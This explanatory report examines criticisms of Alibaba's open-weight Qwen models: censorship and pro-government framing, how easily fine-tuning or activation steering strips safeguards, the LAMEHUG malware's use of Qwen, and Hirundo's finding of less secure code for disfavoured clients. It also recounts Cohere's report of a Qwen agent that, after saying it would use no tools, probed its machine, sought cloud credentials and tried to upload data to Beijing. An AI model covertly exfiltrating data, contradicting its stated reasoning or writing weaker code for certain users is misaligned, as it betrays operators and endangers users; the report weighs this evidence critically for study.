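# Criticisms of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models: content controls, misuse and benchmarks

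## What is Qwen, and why did Alibaba give its weights away?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Most work with text and code, and others handle images, speech or music. Alibaba began letting people download Qwen models for free in August 2023, and three years later it had published more than 460 of them, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Other AI developers build on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, used Qwen to train some of the smaller versions of its R1 model, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of an interview that the Chinese outlet LatePost published in April 2025.

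### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A developer who releases a model with "open weights" publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Alibaba and most journalists call this "open source", but the training data and training code may stay private.

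The weights begin as random numbers. In the first and most expensive phase of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next fragment of text better. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since either could plausibly come next in a document.

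The developer turns the base model into a chat model by training it further on example conversations. This is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the answers, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model acquires its style of answering and most of its refusals during this second phase of training.

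Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training and can change how the model behaves. A model made by altering someone else's published weights is called a derivative model.

Alibaba cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can log requests, filter answers, ban a customer, fix a fault overnight or retire the model. People who download Qwen's weights can run them on their own computers without an internet connection, and Alibaba never learns what they asked. The company can take down its download page, publish a better version or sue over a breach of the licence, but existing copies will still work, including those that other people have uploaded elsewhere. Corrections reach only the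 users who choose to install them.

That independence attracts many customers. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV hosted a panel of Alibaba executives and companies that use their models, and Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* gives the transcript in English. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, valued the security of open models and the ability to modify them and, to some extent, run them locally. Wang Qian, who founded a robotics company, was building a model for physical environments and wanted to take the language and vision parts from elsewhere. Wang's team could not have integrated a closed model deeply enough to do that.

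### Content controls and safeguards

Two kinds of trained behaviour matter for the criticisms of Qwen, and they are easy to confuse because both often appear as refusals. Content controls are refusals, evasions or official narratives on subjects politically sensitive in China. A model with such controls might decline to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, change the subject, or give the government's version. Safeguards are refusals and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as writing malware or explaining how to make a weapon.

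Critics object both to Qwen's content controls and to its weak safeguards, and these complaints are in some tension. Fine-tuning that teaches a model never to refuse may remove both the controls and the safeguards, while a developer who found a way to make refusals permanent could make the political ones permanent too. Content controls also go beyond refusals. A model can fluently repeat an official account, and a user who does not already know the subject may not notice. Chinese rules on AI output explain why a company in Alibaba's position would want content controls at home, but publishing the weights also brings those controls to users in countries where the rules do not apply.

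### Zhou Jingren's case for openness

When LatePost interviewed Zhou Jingren in 2025, Zhou was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, which developed Qwen. LatePost described Zhou as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, but Lin Junyang, the technical lead, ran much of the open-source work and was its public face.

Zhou gave two reasons for the policy. The first was that models would become a basic input to production, as computing and storage already were, and releasing them for free would spread them faster. The second was that openness would improve the models, because talented people anywhere could work on them, companies could try them without having to justify a purchase, and both groups would report back on what worked. According to Pandaily, Zhou explained the sizes of Qwen3, the generation released that day, in the same terms. He said the version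 with 4 billion parameters (another word for weights) suited phones, the 8-billion version suited personal computers and cars, and companies liked the 32-billion version best.

LatePost asked whether Alibaba risked giving away business that a closed model would have earned. Zhou replied that keeping models closed was the greater risk, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. Zhou cited Android and Spark, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data. The comparison with Spark is loose, because outside programmers can submit changes to Spark's source code, and the good changes go into the next release. Improvements that a developer makes to a copy of Qwen can't be merged in quite the same way, so Alibaba gains from them only if it studies the method and trains its own model accordingly.

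At the CCTV panel, Zhou also argued that a few giants could end up controlling advanced AI because few companies can afford the computing power, and that open models let many more people take part. Zhou added that openness was giving Chinese models the potential to shape technical standards instead of following them.

Both times, Zhou linked the models to Alibaba's cloud business. He told LatePost that the models and the cloud had equal priority, since a weak model makes the cloud service less useful and a weak cloud makes a good model expensive to run. Zhang Liang, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, said one source of income is customers with technical staff, who rent computing power on Alibaba's PAI platform to run open models.

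Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, made the commercial argument more directly at a summit in Dubai. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) recounts his argument that companies that only develop models struggle to earn anything from a free product, unlike companies that also own the layers around the model. Alibaba gives Qwen away and charges people who train and run models on its infrastructure. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025, and its AI-related revenue had more than doubled year on year for nine consecutive quarters.

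Those figures are consistent with Tsai's account but are only weak evidence for it. They do not separate customers who came because of the open Qwen models from those who would have come anyway, and Alibaba's cloud also hosts other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. Someone who downloads Qwen can run it on an American cloud or their own computer without paying Alibaba. The plan depends on enough of these users choosing Alibaba's servers, which is presumably why Zhou so strongly emphasized tuning the models and the cloud together.

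### How widely Qwen has spread

The policy has plainly succeeded in getting developers to use the models. Most of the running totals come from Alibaba or from people repeating its numbers. *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a Chinese DoNews column on Qwen's new head, reported the September 2026 figures from a speech.

| Date | Downloads | Derivative models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 | Pandaily |
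| January 2026 | over 700 million | about 180,000 | Geopolitechs |
| February 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | Alibaba |
| September 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | DoNews |

The latest figure of 3 billion downloads is probably the total for the whole Qwen series, as Alibaba presented it in the September speech. Fortune reported in August that all 3 billion had happened in the previous six months, but Alibaba was already claiming more than a billion in February, which would have put the August total at about 4 billion. Downloads are also a poor count of users, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly.

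Outside counts support the general picture. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed 151,448 models derived from Qwen in its August 2026 report, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. That is about half of Alibaba's own total, which may include models on other sites, but 2.6 times the number derived from Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. People added roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, according to the same report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, so the growth did not come only from bursts around launches. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, found that Chinese models as a group passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025.

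This makes the criticisms more important, because a flaw in a popular Qwen model may also appear in thousands of products whose users have never heard of Qwen.

### New leadership and a closed flagship

Qwen's leadership changed in 2026. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reported that Lin Junyang announced a sudden departure on 4 March. Zhou took over as temporary head of Qwen, according to *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026), a news item about the eventual successor that draws on LatePost's reporting.

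Zhou's own job then changed twice. On 8 April, Alibaba turned Tongyi Lab into a larger business unit under Zhou, who gave up the post of chief technology officer at Alibaba Cloud. On 8 June, the company merged that unit into a new division, Token Foundry, which reports directly to the chief executive, Wu Yongming. Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist, with a new research institute to set up. These dates come from 林 (2026), *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？*, a Chinese news report on rumours that Zhou had resigned. Alibaba denied the rumours on 14 June. Liu Dayiheng, who had worked on Qwen from its early days, became head of Qwen in September. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* attributed the news to two employees, and Liu first spoke publicly as head of Qwen on 22 September.

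In that speech Liu promised that Qwen would stay open. Eight weeks later, on 16 November, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Developers can use it only through Alibaba's apps and its paid service, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). A token is a fragment of text, the unit in which AI companies bill. In August the company had promised to publish the weights of the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, within about a week of its launch, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026).

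Alibaba still plans to release open weights for the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in stages, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, and Liu had named a 27-billion-parameter version as the first. But the company now appears to be holding back its most capable model. In DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), a commentary on Zhou's absence from the main stage in September, a columnist argued that Alibaba had switched from judging its AI work by test scores to judging it by tokens sold. That is one writer's interpretation of a reorganisation, though the closed release two months later is consistent with it.

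Keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed gives Alibaba control that it gave up with the earlier models, because it can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Outsiders can put questions to the model but cannot examine its weights or retrain it to see what changes. Much of the criticism of Qwen exists because Alibaba let people do those things with the earlier models.

Zhou did not comment on censorship, misuse or leaked test questions in the LatePost interview or on the CCTV panel, and nobody asked about them. Zhou may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, since these were only two appearances, one of them on state television among Alibaba's customers. Zhou came closest when LatePost asked how Zhou knew that the open models had succeeded. Zhou pointed to downloads and derivatives, and then to a benchmark on which a Qwen model had beaten DeepSeek's R1, but did not discuss how far such scores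 can be trusted.

Critics of the open Qwen models make three main charges. The first is that the weights carry Chinese state censorship to everyone who downloads them. The second is that users can easily remove the safeguards, leaving a capable model that will help with malware or worse. The third is that some of Qwen's benchmark scores reflect test questions the models memorised in training.

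## How does Chinese state censorship appear in the Qwen models?

Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must keep the answers within political limits. The main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches.

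*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025 in which the Chinese regulator made companies change their models to restrict politically sensitive content.

### Do the rules cover published weights?

China's generative AI Measures probably don't directly require Alibaba to censor the weights it publishes. Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not provide a service to the public in mainland China. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that a news site covering censorship looked for a rule specifically about publishing weights and found none. On that reading, Alibaba could give foreign developers an uncensored Qwen without breaking the Measures. Pan and Xu read the rules more broadly, as requiring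 government approval for every Chinese model before release, though Article 17 as they quote it covers only services to the public.

Alibaba may have two reasons to train the controls into the weights anyway, though both are guesses. It runs Qwen as a chatbot in China, where the rules clearly apply, and building one version is cheaper than building and testing two. It would also be awkward for a large Chinese company to publish a model that generates text mocking Xi Jinping, even if Article 2 permits it.

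### Filters on Alibaba's servers

Alibaba can filter what its chatbot shows users, but people who download the weights get only the behaviour the model learned in training. Tests of Alibaba's website may therefore show censorship that tests of the downloaded model do not.

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters on five Chinese chatbots for their 2026 paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They entered 80 sensitive questions five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the server. Alibaba's site, which ran Qwen2.5-Max, blocked 16 of the questions at least once in English, 24 in simplified Chinese and 22 in traditional Chinese. The sites of Baidu, Kimi and DeepSeek all blocked more.

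About three quarters of the blocks on Alibaba's site happened before the model received the question, and the rest happened after it had started to answer. When the researchers asked who the leader of China was, the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. The network traffic contained an accurate reply naming Xi Jinping, which shows that the model had not been trained to refuse the question.

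SpeechMap, a public project that tests what AI models will discuss, tested the Qwen3 generation in May 2025 and found censorship in the weights as well. According to anoni.net's summary, the open-weight models were broadly censored on topics critical of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and sometimes in Finnish. Qwen-Max, a commercial model that Alibaba hosts, returned many errors, which SpeechMap took to be a further layer of censorship on the server. Errors can have other causes, but Ablove and colleagues had seen Alibaba's site reject sensitive questions in the same way two months earlier.

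### How often do the downloadable models refuse?

According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), SpeechMap asked several Chinese models 50 China-sensitive questions in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. Another AI model then sorted the responses into open answers, evasions and refusals.

Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, reported in the newsletter *China Chatbot 20* that the largest Qwen3 model gave open answers to around 60% of the English questions it was asked. DeepSeek's R1 refused and evaded more questions than Qwen3 in all three languages tested. Colville suggested that DeepSeek was concentrating on compliance in China while Alibaba tried to attract foreign users in foreign languages.

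Colville also read the English answers and found that Qwen3 refused outright any request that mocked Xi, mentioned Tiananmen or satirised the national anthem. But it wrote a full speech condemning China's treatment of Tibetan culture, apparently because a speech is openly one person's opinion. A request for an essay on a comparable subject would have produced the official line. So a user can sometimes get around the controls by changing the format of the request, and a test's result depends partly on how its questions are worded.

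The 60% figure may overstate how open Qwen is. Colville pointed out that some answers marked as open contained little that the Party would mind. When asked for a satirical essay on the number of surveillance cameras in China, the model satirised various things about Chinese society but did not mention privacy. Another question was about environmental disasters caused by economic growth, a subject Xi himself discusses.

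The most careful academic comparison of Chinese and American models did not include Qwen. Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, published it in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked four Chinese and five American models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

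Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified versions of Qwen, asked Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in October 2026. It used only the Chinese versions and had another language model judge whether each answer was censored. Interpretic counted 113 of the questions as sensitive, and the judge marked 98 of the answers to them (87%) as censored. After Interpretic edited the model's weights, that number fell to 4. Interpretic then released the edited model, so it had an interest in showing a large drop.

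The 87% figure is best treated as provisional. According to anoni.net, Interpretic's model page does not identify the judge or mention any human check of its verdicts, and it describes the edit only as a "targeted weight edit", with no paper or code. The count is also slightly odd, because Pan and Xu class 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive, which leaves 115. The fall from 98 to 4 suggests that the judge was not marking everything as censored, but Interpretic warns that an answer that passes may still be wrong.

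Qwen's 87% also can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's 36%, because the two studies measured censorship differently. Pan and Xu used all 145 questions and detected refusals mainly by looking for stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". Interpretic's judge could also mark a fluent but evasive answer as censored, and its 87% leaves out the easier questions.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports an even higher figure: Qwen3-Next-80B refused 92% of 340 prompts about Chinese politics. This study too counted official narratives and changes of subject as refusals, and it took its prompts from a collection of questions that usually provoke refusals. The same model refused about 25% of prompts about politics in other countries, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, so some of its reticence is about politics generally, but most of it concerns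 China.

### Favourable framing

Counting refusals misses the answers that users are least likely to question. In Colville's reading, Qwen3 explained the good side of a policy when a request called for a factual format and the Party had a settled position, as it does on Hong Kong or on China's version of democracy. The model's written reasoning referred to clearing up "misunderstandings" and treated government information as the most reliable evidence. Its answer on Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has suppressed, stated that the authorities had banned practitioners "according to law".

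The China Media Project also got Qwen3 to produce what looked like its internal instructions, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. For questions about China, the instructions included keeping the answer "positive and constructive" and avoiding negative statements. For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instruction was to be "neutral and objective". A language model can invent instructions that nobody gave it, so this is poor evidence of what Alibaba's engineers wrote. It is better evidence of how the model behaves, because the text differed by country as one would expect if training had rewarded different tones.

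In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues treat Qwen as a case study in what they call "information guidance", a broader aim than stopping people from reading things. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence operations, funded the report.

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics on 28 September 2026. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report. In the other cases, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha competes with all three companies, and judging whether an answer is balanced is more subjective than identifying a refusal.

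Four days later, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported on research that found China-friendly narratives embedded in Qwen. The model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and CBS said it had "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

### What is inside the weights?

The Qwen3 models whose internals researchers have examined contain much of the information about the events, but the chat model withholds it. Saying that these models have "no memory" of the events is therefore wrong, because that would mean Alibaba had kept the events out of the training text and no editing could bring them back.

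*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen3-8B with that of a similar-sized Llama model from Meta, and found a "feature" in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it while the model is writing. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Weakening the feature made it give a more truthful answer, and strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda. The equivalent change had almost no effect on Llama.

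They also found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status, but unlike the main feature, these did not appear every time they repeated the analysis.

Llama also had a political feature, for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model insist on American superiority. Chinese models are therefore not the only ones with a national slant, but without this intervention, Llama gave a balanced answer where Qwen refused to answer. Bricken works at Anthropic, one of Qwen's American competitors, and an Anthropic model scored the answers. The researchers do not say whether Alibaba deliberately trained Qwen's feature into the model or it came from the data.

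García-Ferrero and colleagues cut Qwen3-Next-80B's refusals of Chinese political questions from 92% to 24% by shifting the model's internal activity away from refusal as it ran, without retraining it. The model still refused 99 of 100 requests for harmful material, the same number as before. Its political content controls can evidently be separated from its safeguards against harmful requests, at least to a useful degree.

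Political refusals and refusals of harmful requests were harder to separate in smaller models. In two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, the same method cut political refusals to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 55% in one model and from 98% to 78% in the other. The researchers think a small model represents all its refusals in much the same way. The large model refused 99% of harmful requests only with the best of eight configurations. With the other seven, it refused between 81% and 92%. The best configuration also lowered the model's score on an engineering test from 77% to 68%.

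The researchers did not check whether the new answers were true. They report that Qwen still holds substantial knowledge of the censored subjects, including several points of view. However, a method like this can only bring out what the model already learned. The researchers work at Multiverse Computing, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced modified versions of a later Qwen model and another Chinese model.

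### How much comes from the training text?

Some of these answers may come from Qwen's training data rather than from a deliberate effort by Alibaba. China has censored its internet for decades, so Chinese text contains less about protests and dissidents and more of the government's account. Any model trained on that text should pick up some of its slant, wherever the developer is based.

The American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus both took positions closer to Beijing's when questioned in Chinese, according to research reported by Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. In an earlier test of 50 requests, a developer known as xlr8harder found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to answer in Chinese. In *Model Audit*, which compares models' answers in Chinese and English, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%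 of prompts, slightly more than the 22.5% refused by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many of those refusals concerned leaders outside China.

Pan and Xu tested whether training text alone could explain why Chinese models refuse more questions than American ones. If it could, refusals should depend more on the language of the question than on the model's country of origin. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages. The gap between countries was also smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general. The researchers caution that they compared models at one point in time and cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

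That result may not fully apply to Qwen, whose willingness to answer seems to depend heavily on the language of the request. In xlr8harder's test, Qwen2.5-72B was "quite compliant" in English but answered only about half of the sensitive requests in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. SpeechMap found a similar pattern in Qwen3. Some of that gap probably comes from the training text, and some may come from Alibaba training the model more strictly in Chinese because its regulator reads Chinese.

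The flat refusals most likely come from deliberate training, because training text alone doesn't easily explain them. English writing about Tiananmen Square is plentiful and mostly critical of the Chinese government, yet Qwen3 refused the subject in English too. Qwen3-8B also gave a more truthful answer once researchers weakened a single feature. These results suggest that the models learned the facts and then learned not to give them. The softer official framing could have come from the training text or from deliberate training, and outsiders can't easily tell which without the training data.

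As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no response from the Qwen team to Interpretic's measurements or to tests of Qwen's code by another company, Hirundo.

### Do models built on Qwen inherit the controls?

Many models adapted from Qwen probably retain its censorship, because fine-tuning mostly changes the behaviour that the new examples cover. A company that adapts Qwen for insurance claims has no reason to include questions about Hong Kong. Pan and Xu mention that potential users of GeoGPT, a geology chatbot built on Qwen, raised concerns in 2024 about what censorship might lead it to leave out. Those concerns do not establish how much censorship survived the adaptation.

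The closest thing to a direct test gave an ambiguous result. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a second feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and it worked much like the first. DeepSeek made that model by training a small Qwen3 model on text from its own R1. Since R1 is more heavily censored than Qwen3, the feature could have come from either model.

Developers can try to remove the controls, as Interpretic and Multiverse did, but success in one language may not extend to another. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. When xlr8harder tested it in Chinese, it still refused many of the requests.

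## How easily can Qwen's safeguards be removed, and can its weights be trusted?

Anyone with a little technical skill can remove most refusals from Qwen and other popular open models. A model learns chemistry, programming and much else from its training text before its developer trains it to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Refusal training mostly leaves that knowledge in place, and anyone who has the weights can then train the model to stop refusing.

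Before Qwen became popular, researchers had already shown that fine-tuning could remove most of an open-weight model's safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell to about 1%, and it did about as well as before on tests of general ability.

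*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) then showed that safeguards could be removed without fine-tuning. In 13 chat models, including early Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma, refusal depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped most refusals and barely changed scores on most standard tests. The edited Llama 2 models still refused many harmful requests if the prompt included Meta's safety instructions, whereas such instructions made little difference to the edited Qwen models. This gives Llama no real protection, because anyone running the weights can leave the instructions out.

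Qwen3 has the same weakness. García-Ferrero and colleagues accidentally weakened a small Qwen3 model's safeguards while trying to remove only its political refusals. Someone trying to remove the safeguards would presumably weaken them further.

Alibaba's licences do little to prevent this. Qwen3 was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows broad use, modification and redistribution (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Meta's Llama licence forbids various harmful uses, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

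### Are closed models safer?

Closed models can also lose their safeguards if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI still controls its model, so it can screen the training examples or close the customer's account.

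Developers of open models can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Extensive attempts to teach those models the subject afterwards failed, although the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. OpenAI filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data of its open gpt-oss models. Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly it filters.

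Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as advocating that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did so less often, but the effect was stronger in it than in the other open models they tested. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. A company that adapts Qwen for a narrow job therefore needs to test it on other subjects too.

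### What misuse has anyone documented?

In the introduction to *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues warn that some Chinese models, "especially older Qwen models and DeepSeek", could help bad actors learn to make explosives, poisons and chemical weapons. They also found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese. Qwen's political controls are also weaker in English, and the two patterns may have the same cause.

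The study is qualitative, so it does not show how much the models would add to what a determined person could find with a search engine. Tricking a model with a prompt doesn't require its weights, so this danger is not unique to open models.

The best-known case of criminals or spies using Qwen is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025. Attackers emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies from a compromised account. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through Hugging Face's online service and received commands to run on the victim's computer. These commands collected information about the machine and copied office documents and PDFs, which the malware sent to the attackers. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

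Open weights probably made little difference to LAMEHUG. The attackers used a hosted copy of Qwen that Hugging Face could cut off, so they gave up the main advantage of downloading a model. They also didn't need to remove any safeguards, because listing a computer's hardware and copying documents are ordinary administrative tasks. Other malware has used closed models. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Open weights did give the LAMEHUG attackers a fallback, since they could have moved Qwen to their own server if Hugging Face had blocked them.

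Known cases may well understate how much misuse occurs, so their small number is weak evidence that misuse is rare. LAMEHUG had to contact Hugging Face, which left traces for investigators to find. Someone who writes malware with a modified Qwen on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central data source fully tracks where open models end up.

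### Does Qwen write less secure code for some customers?

Two companies reported in October 2026 that Qwen might also harm users who, unlike those in the cases so far, had not asked for anything harmful.

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open models, repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same small web service, which had to handle registration, login and the storage of private text. Only the sentence naming the client in the instructions varied. Hirundo then ran standard attacks on the finished apps and counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded.

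*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that 70% of apps for a US defence contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. When the instructions also told the model to write secure code, 74% of apps for the American contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% for a neutral client. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for the neutral client. Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

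The gaps may be real and still be weak evidence about Qwen's code in general. Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because that task had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. It also picked the American and Hong Kong clients as edge cases. Even the favoured clients got bad code, so putting any of these apps online without a security review would be risky.

Hirundo then retrained the model to remove the unwanted behaviour. Hirundo classed 46.6% of the original model's answers to CCPC-500, its own set of 500 questions, as censored, biased or propagandistic, compared with 4.0% of the retrained model's. The three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant after retraining. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model wrote about as many working apps as the original and about as many exploitable ones.

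Hirundo argues that this proves the gaps were in the weights. In some sense they must have been, since the weights produce the code the model writes, but that doesn't tell us how they got there. The retrained model still had one significant gap between the American contractor and the neutral client, which Hirundo interprets as the model responding to the client's type of organisation instead of its country. A model might simply write a different sort of program for a defence contractor, with more places for mistakes.

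Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. It could be an unintended side effect of political training. The American security company CrowdStrike suggested a similar effect in DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025, after finding that the model wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike compared this result with the spread of bad behaviour described in *Emergent Misalignment*. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results.

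### Did Qwen try to send data to Beijing?

On 26 October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to contact a server in Beijing without being asked. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* challenged the assumption that customers' data can't leave their premises if they run the model on their own servers.

Weights cannot send anything by themselves, but many companies now run models as agents, where a program carries out the commands the model writes. If that program has internet access, the model can upload files.

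Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an August preview of the Qwen4 design, on a Microsoft benchmark of tasks for security analysts. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model, asked to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

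Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere calculated that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could produce up to 100 such attempts in that time. That estimate assumes the service's work resembles Cohere's tests, but an agent that answers refund questions has much less reason to write upload commands than one that studies malicious downloads.

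Cohere then looked for the trigger by "prefilling", which here meant giving the model the start of its own command and letting it continue. It collected hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere considers this an attempt to grab credentials, although its test machine had none.

When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Addresses on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, with an Alibaba file service appearing most often.

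Critics objected that prefilling had steered the model towards the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. They have a point about the 92%, because a command to save a download needs an address and almost any competent model would supply one. Most of the increase in watchlist addresses probably has the same cause. If both figures are shares of all continuations, watchlist hosts went from about an eighth of the addresses to a quarter, a much smaller change than 0.5% to 23% suggests. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without any prefilling, and that attempt still needs an explanation.

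*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes other weaknesses. Cohere published only one record of an upload attempt, and it ends before the command's result. Nobody had run the same test on Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek, so the behaviour may not be unique to Qwen. VentureBeat checked the storage address and found nothing there, though the address might have existed earlier.

Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells its own models to businesses and governments. The same post promoted those models and called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models run on government computers. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that within hours developers called the company clearly conflicted. Cohere answered some of the doubts by publishing its raw records and a script for repeating the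 prefilled tests.

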